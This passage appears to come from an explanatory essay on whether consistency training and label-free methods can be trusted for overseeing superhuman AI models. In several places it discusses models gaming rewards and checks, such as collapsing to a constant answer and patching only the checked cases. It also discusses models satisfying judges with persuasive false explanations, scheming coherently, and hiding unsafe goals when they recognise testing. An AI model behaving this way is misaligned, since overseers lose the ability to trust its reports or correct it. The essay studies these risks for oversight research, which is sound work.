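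Features more obvious than truth can mislead these methods. The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem. When the prompt added that a professor favored one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion fits the symmetry rule as well as truth does, because a professor who favors one solution rejects the other.

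In another test, the model had to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Asking explicitly about factual correctness did not fix this.

Canavan and colleagues tested methods on unbalanced data, where the model had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malware. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. A method trained instead on labeled comparisons of numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

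On math problems, CCS did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, but clearly worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues had expected both kinds of imbalance to hurt performance.

*Questions with no answer.* This dataset mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the math and undecided about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the math. This share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of statement alike and approaches 100% if it stays undecided about the opinions. Every method without correct labels for these data scored below 60%, although some were good at separating right from wrong math solutions. A symmetry rule can contribute to these low scores. The CCS formula,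 for example, rewards confident, opposite answers even when neither is objectively true.

Combining several label-free predictors or adding labeled examples from an easier task sometimes helped, but neither reliably solved any of the three problems. A developer without correct labels would have no direct way to notice such a failure, because the predicted labels would still look consistent.

### A model that answers 0

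Majority-vote training uses an even simpler rule: a model should give the same answer each time it tries a problem. The model answers a problem several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, so training doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on science problems. It improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 its final answer to every problem was 0, and each attempt earned the full reward because they all gave the same answer. On a problem asking for the amount of sucrose in a solution, the model worked out the correct 68.4 grams and then answered 0.

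In these experiments, majority-vote training helped only models with extra training in mathematics. It also failed on Llama 3.2 3B, but it worked after Rahman and colleagues trained the model on worked-out reasoning for 43,500 math problems. The gain was larger if the model had already been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Preparing it with solutions that left out the reasoning did not work. The agreement reward was the same in each case, so the difference came from what the model could already do.

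For a single problem, it is easy to see why the reward adds no information. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right one 40% and another wrong one 10%. If an answer's reward is the chance that another attempt agrees with it, the average reward is

$$0.5^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.42.$$

The leading wrong answer earns 0.5, above average, so training makes it more common, while the right answer earns 0.4 and becomes rarer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) shows that, without enough encouragement to explore, training on one problem settles on whichever answer leads at the start. Encouraging all answers equally can keep the right one among the samples but can't move it ahead of a wrong majority. In an experiment on math problems, adding a bonus for rare answers preserved more correct answers but lowered the model's accuracy on a single attempt.

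### Errors that cancel across problems

Training on many problems at once can still correct a wrong majority answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) argues that this depends on whether the errors on different problems push the model in the same direction. Each training step adds up the changes from a batch of problems. Changes that teach better reasoning partly point the same way and reinforce each other, while unrelated errors mostly cancel.

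Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of problems with a wrong majority and $B$ the number of problems in a batch. If single errors are about as large as single correct changes, the size $R$ of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, is given by

$$R^2 = \varepsilon \, \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}.$$

$\rho_g$ measures how closely the correct changes from different problems align, and $\rho_e$ does the same for the errors. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, $\rho_g$ was about 0.02 on problems where the majority answer was right, while $\rho_e$ was close to zero. With $\rho_g = 0.02$, $\rho_e = 0$ and 30% of majority answers wrong, $R$ is about 0.22 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.08 for 2,560. But if the errors align as closely as the correct changes, $R$ never falls below 0.3, however large the batch.

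Wilson and colleagues tested this on a smaller Qwen3 model by corrupting correct rewards in two ways. They compared the resulting updates with the update from correct rewards, using a measure that is 1 when two updates point the same way and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the measure at about 1. Flipping about the same share based on answer length lowered it to 0.29, and flipping 31% that way lowered it to −0.13. Updates from majority-vote rewards scored 0.997, and in all five models tested, their direction was indistinguishable from that of updates from correct rewards.

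The 4-billion-parameter model also improved in both accuracy and agreement on problems outside its training data. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard math problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

Correct rewards still worked better. On a broader set of 500 problems, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct rewards. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 and 26.2 percentage points respectively. Majority-vote training therefore mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt an answer it would previously have reached by voting.

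This account helps explain the model that answered 0, although Wilson and colleagues did not study that case. Answering 0 is the same error on every problem, so the errors can't cancel. Once every attempt agrees, they all earn the same reward. The training method compares each attempt with the average for its problem, so training no longer moves the model away from 0. Wilson and colleagues analyzed only 20 training steps, compared with 846 in that example. Even over nine of the 20 steps, errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

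They expect majority-vote rewards to fail on widely held misconceptions, where a model makes related mistakes on many questions. A larger batch would not help, because it would contain more examples of the same mistake. Africa and Mani similarly found that consistency training can strengthen a fault the model already shows consistently.

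## Does the warning carry over to models people cannot grade?

In most of these experiments, researchers could tell whether consistency training had gone wrong because they had correct answers to compare with the model's. The overseers of a superhuman model, meaning the people responsible for checking its work, would often have only the model's agreement with itself. For them, patching is a problem of evidence:

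1. Overseers can check only some of the relations that a model's answers should satisfy.
2. Consistency training removes violations of the relations they check.
3. The improvement need not extend to relations they don't check.
4. So once a model has trained on a set of checks, passing them is weak evidence that its other answers fit together.

Experiments support the three premises for models that people can still grade. Extending the premises to superhuman models takes some guesswork, and some premises require more than others.

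### Testing the premises

The number of possible checks grows much faster than the number of questions. A thousand questions form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these need no check, because most questions are unrelated, but somebody has to find the pairs and groups that do need one.

*Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this as an open problem. Existing experiments mostly use questions with obvious variants, such as "if A, then B" and its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A". In general, the model would have to discover which other questions bear on its answer. According to AISI, nobody knows whether consistency on any fixed-size subset of questions is enough for consistency overall.

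Overseers will therefore miss some of the relations that should hold between a model's answers, but the claim that they will miss the important ones is an extrapolation. A beginner knows that mirroring a chess board should not change its evaluation, but it may take a strong player to see that two different-looking positions lead to the same endgame and deserve the same score. If a superhuman model mainly violates relations that few people can recognize, its overseers won't think to test them.

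The second premise has good support, although training rarely removes every violation. Training removed more than 80% of violations of three forecasting rules and roughly halved a judge model's inconsistency. Instructions are less reliable than training. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to restate each question in a standard form before answering, hoping that different wordings would lead to the same restatement, but strong violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 14.4%.

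There is little evidence from superhuman models. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela but did not train it. The closest case is the blog-post task, where the models did much better than people, but that task involved only one narrow skill and one simple rule.

A few failures are enough to show that improvement does not always transfer. Training on thousands of reversed facts left accuracy on other facts at 0%. Correcting forecasts to follow the negation rule made them less consistent with five other rules. After training on implication, a Llama model gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. But improvement sometimes does transfer, since training against one sycophantic cue also reduced the average effect of eight others.

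More varied training data seems to help. Hejabi and colleagues trained models on five question formats, then on ten, and tested them on five others. Training on more formats generally increased agreement on the held-out ones, though agreement dipped slightly at one point on one dataset. All the formats tested the same relation, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on more relations would help with a new one.

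Fluri and colleagues asked about this in 2023. They pointed out that developers can train against a finite list of rules, but not against the general idea of a consistent picture of the world. If improvement on some checks carried over to others, overseers could have some confidence in their measurements of superhuman models. Fluri and colleagues considered their own negative result with GPT-4 only a small piece of evidence.

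It is also unclear whether transfer improves or worsens as models become more capable. In Africa and Mani's experiments, reward hacking usually fell in the smaller models but rose in every run on the two largest, so a result at one scale may not hold at a larger one.

### What a pass is worth before and after training

Some invented numbers show why a check loses its value as evidence once a model has trained on it. Suppose an overseer thinks a model is equally likely to be coherent or incoherent. A coherent model passes a typical check 95% of the time, and an incoherent one passes 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds as follows:

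$$\frac{P(\text{coherent} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{incoherent} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{coherent})}{P(\text{incoherent})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{coherent})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{incoherent})}.$$

The last fraction is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, so a pass raises the probability that the model is coherent from 50% to about 83%.

The developer then trains the model on these checks. Afterwards, the model would pass them 98% of the time whether it had become coherent or had been fixed only on the cases that were checked.

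| Checks | Coherent model passes | Incoherent or patched model passes | A pass favors coherence by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 20% | 4.75 to 1 |
| The same checks after training | 98% | 98% | 1 to 1 |
| Held-out checks after training | 95% | 20% | 4.75 to 1 |

Before training, an incoherent model fails the checks with probability 0.80 and a coherent one with probability 0.05, so a failure favors incoherence by 16 to 1. After training, both kinds of model fail the trained checks equally often, so neither a pass nor a failure changes the probability that a model is coherent.

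The overseer may still have reason to be more confident, because training can make an incoherent model coherent. If earlier experiments suggested that it does so half the time, the probability of coherence would rise from 50% to 75%. That increase would come from the experiments, so the overseer could calculate it without rerunning the trained checks. Passing a held-out check would then raise the probability to about 93%.

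A held-out check is weaker evidence of coherence if it resembles the trained ones. Suppose a patched model passes 80% of checks that use new facts under the trained rule. Each pass then favors coherence by only 1.19 to 1. Five independent passes together favor it by about 2.4 to 1, which is still weaker evidence than one pass on a check where patching doesn't help.

Even held-out checks can't distinguish an honest model from one that gives false answers that fit together. Africa and Mani did not test scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its overseers would reject, but they expect it to be a coherent fault, like the sycophancy that consistency training tended to strengthen.

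### The case for training on consistency anyway

Avoiding consistency training has a drawback, because ordinary training rewards each answer separately and many faults are invisible in any single answer. Pres and colleagues use sycophancy as their main example. A reply that agrees with the user can look reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite view. Ordinary training might still produce a consistent model with enough varied data, but Pres and colleagues point out that developers have already used much of the text they can easily get, and these faults persist.

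They therefore want developers to train for consistency in general instead of fixing one fault at a time, and they hope this training will generalize as instruction tuning did.

Their support for this hope is indirect. They observe that models generalize better when they have to respect the symmetries of a problem. They also show that many existing methods, from reducing sycophancy to making a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, fit one general formula. The idea that learning one relation teaches a model another is still a conjecture, because a shared formula shows only that developers can reuse the same training tools.

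The comparison with instruction tuning is weak in one respect. A model can learn to follow an instruction because it appears in the prompt, but a consistency relation usually involves another question that isn't there. For example, when a model decides whether to grant bail, its prompt doesn't include the version of the case in which the defendant committed more crimes. The model has to infer that its answer to one case limits its answer to the other.

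To test the conjecture directly, researchers could train copies of a model on 5, 10 and 20 kinds of relation, then test every copy on the same ten other kinds. If consistency training works like instruction tuning, consistency on those ten should rise with the number of kinds used in training.

Somebody also has to specify the relations. Pres and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their approach only moves the difficulty to this step. They reply that recognizing whether two answers conflict is easier than writing consistent answers, so language models can do much of the judging. That may be true for a single pair, but judge models missed many violations when they had to apply 57 rules at once.

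Pres and colleagues also take two safety concerns seriously. The first is that if people's judgments define what counts as consistent, a model can learn to satisfy the judges rather than be consistent, for example by giving persuasive but false explanations. The second is that consistent behavior and explanations don't guarantee honesty.

Training for consistency across many situations may also encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, because storing "what I tend to do" is more compact than storing each behavior separately. A model with such a picture might recognize when somebody is training or testing it. If it had come to pursue an unsafe goal consistently, it could use that knowledge to hide the goal from its overseers.

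Pres and colleagues don't consider these concerns decisive, though they say that tests for deception and for awareness of being tested remain essential. They expect consistent models to be easier to oversee, because a model trained to describe its own behavior accurately might report that it intends to deceive. As evidence, they cite an earlier study in which models reported their own misalignment. They also argue that deception becomes harder to keep up as the checks cover more varied situations. But AISI lists how much the checks must cover as an open question.

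### Where reversal is a poor guide

Oversight often requires judging something in the prompt, such as a plan or a piece of code, rather than recalling facts. Consistency training carried over to new cases more easily when the prompt contained everything the model had to compare, so the warning is weaker for those tasks.

The warning is stronger when a model's advantage over people comes from what it knows. AISI's example is advice on designing an experiment, where feedback arrives only after somebody runs it. Such advice could depend on many facts that aren't in the prompt, and a contradiction among them would be as hard to see as a fact that the model can't reverse.

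The reversal experiments also tested added text, not a consistency loss. Direct evidence about consistency losses is mixed. A symmetry loss also helped with transitivity, but an implication loss made negation worse. The reversal curse suggests that untrained cases stay as they were, so it would not have predicted either result.

Reasoning before answering is more promising. It nearly closed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions. A model that reasons can also consider what else its answer implies and correct a contradiction before anyone checks. Current models already reason before many answers, so experiments on models that answer immediately may exaggerate the problem.

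However, a reasoning model still has to identify the right relation. GPT-4 did not improve on paraphrases or Bayes' rule when its instructions mentioned only negation. Gemini's reasoning carried over to a second invented world, but that world closely resembled the first. Questions that people can't grade may differ much more from the ones they can grade.

### Keeping some relations out of training

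An overseer can keep entire consistency relations out of training and use them only as tests. For example, a developer might train a forecaster on negation and paraphrase, then test it on conditional probabilities. Holding out only some of the negation questions is a weaker safeguard, because a model could learn the negation rule for every question and still be inconsistent in other ways.

The reserved relation must not follow from the trained ones. If a model's probabilities for every statement and its negation add up to 1, then

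$$p(P) = 1 - p(\text{not } P) = p(\text{not not } P).$$

Such a model would automatically pass a test on double negation, even if it had never been trained on that test. Conditional probabilities make a better test, because a forecaster can satisfy the negation rule perfectly and still break the rule that links P, "Q given P" and "P and Q".

A reserved relation also loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose ten training runs all produce patched models, each with a 20% chance of passing the reserved check. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. A developer who releases a model that passed would be releasing one that passed by luck. Requiring each model to pass three independent checks of this kind would reduce the chance that any model qualifies to about 8%.

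Repeated repairs can hide faults in a similar way. AISI describes developers who find models cheating on coding tasks and fix the tasks that allowed it. This is likely to leave the forms of cheating that are harder to catch. If developers retrain a model every time it fails a reserved check, the contradictions that remain may likewise be the ones their checks don't find.

People can test a superhuman model only on held-out relations that they understand. If the model passed, that would still be evidence against the simplest kinds of patching, but overseers would have to assume that consistency on familiar relations predicts consistency on relations nobody has thought of.

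### Inventing new checks after training

Overseers can avoid some of these problems by writing new checks after training. Africa and Mani recommend red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures, after consistency training as well as before it. Their own models' average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Most of the training did not target this behavior, though other kinds of fine-tuning might have caused some of the increase too.

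A search for inconsistencies works better if it uses information from inside the model. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether the facts of a legal case amount to a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact changed the verdict only when the model had been close to undecided. Rewording the fact with the most weight in the model's attention reversed half of the verdicts that had found no violation.

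Like the search for inconsistent chess boards, this method finds more violations of a rule that people already know. Fluri and colleagues don't know whether any search can find the important inconsistencies efficiently, and they warn that finding none doesn't mean there are none. Overseers could ask another AI system to propose new rules, but if it has the same blind spots as the model being checked, it might overlook the same contradictions.

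New rules also have to be sound. Fluri and colleagues expect that, as faults become rarer, testers may need looser rules that usually hold but have exceptions. People or trustworthy models would then have to review each apparent violation. Reviewers may not be able to tell a mistake from a legitimate exception if the model understands the subject better than they do.

Even a simple rule can become unsound when people act on a model's answers. Suppose a widely trusted model forecasts a 90% chance that a bank will fail. Depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the published forecast had been 2%, they might have left their money in and the bank might have survived. Either forecast could be accurate once published, so two copies of the model could disagree without either being wrong. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't yet account for this.

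### Keeping some labeled cases

Labels can expose a model that is consistently wrong, so they are worth keeping for testing even when training doesn't use them. But people can supply reliable labels only for questions they can answer.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes two ways to study whether good behavior extends beyond those questions. Researchers can train a model on easy problems with reliable labels and test it on hard ones. They can also train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, such as GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2, and test it against better answers held back from training. Anthropic suggests that encouraging the strong model to be self-consistent might help it outperform its weak teacher. Researchers have reliable answers for the final test in both experiments, so they can measure transfer directly.

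Overseers of a superhuman model would not have such answers for its hardest questions, and their own mistakes could mislead them about the other questions. Anthropic compares the model to a student who is smarter than the teacher. The student may learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing they are wrong.

Suppose graders label 95% of a set of test questions correctly. A model that always gives the true answer scores 95%, because the graders mark it wrong on the other 5%. A model that always predicts what the graders believe scores 100%. The worse model would score higher, and it could also pass many consistency checks if the graders' beliefs were consistent.

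Outcomes that don't depend on anyone's judgment avoid this problem. People can compare forecasts with later events, and advice on an experiment with its results. But outcomes arrive late, and some questions never get one. Outcomes can also hide errors in individual answers. Leela's game results show that it plays better than people, but they alone would not have identified the boards where its evaluations contradicted each other.
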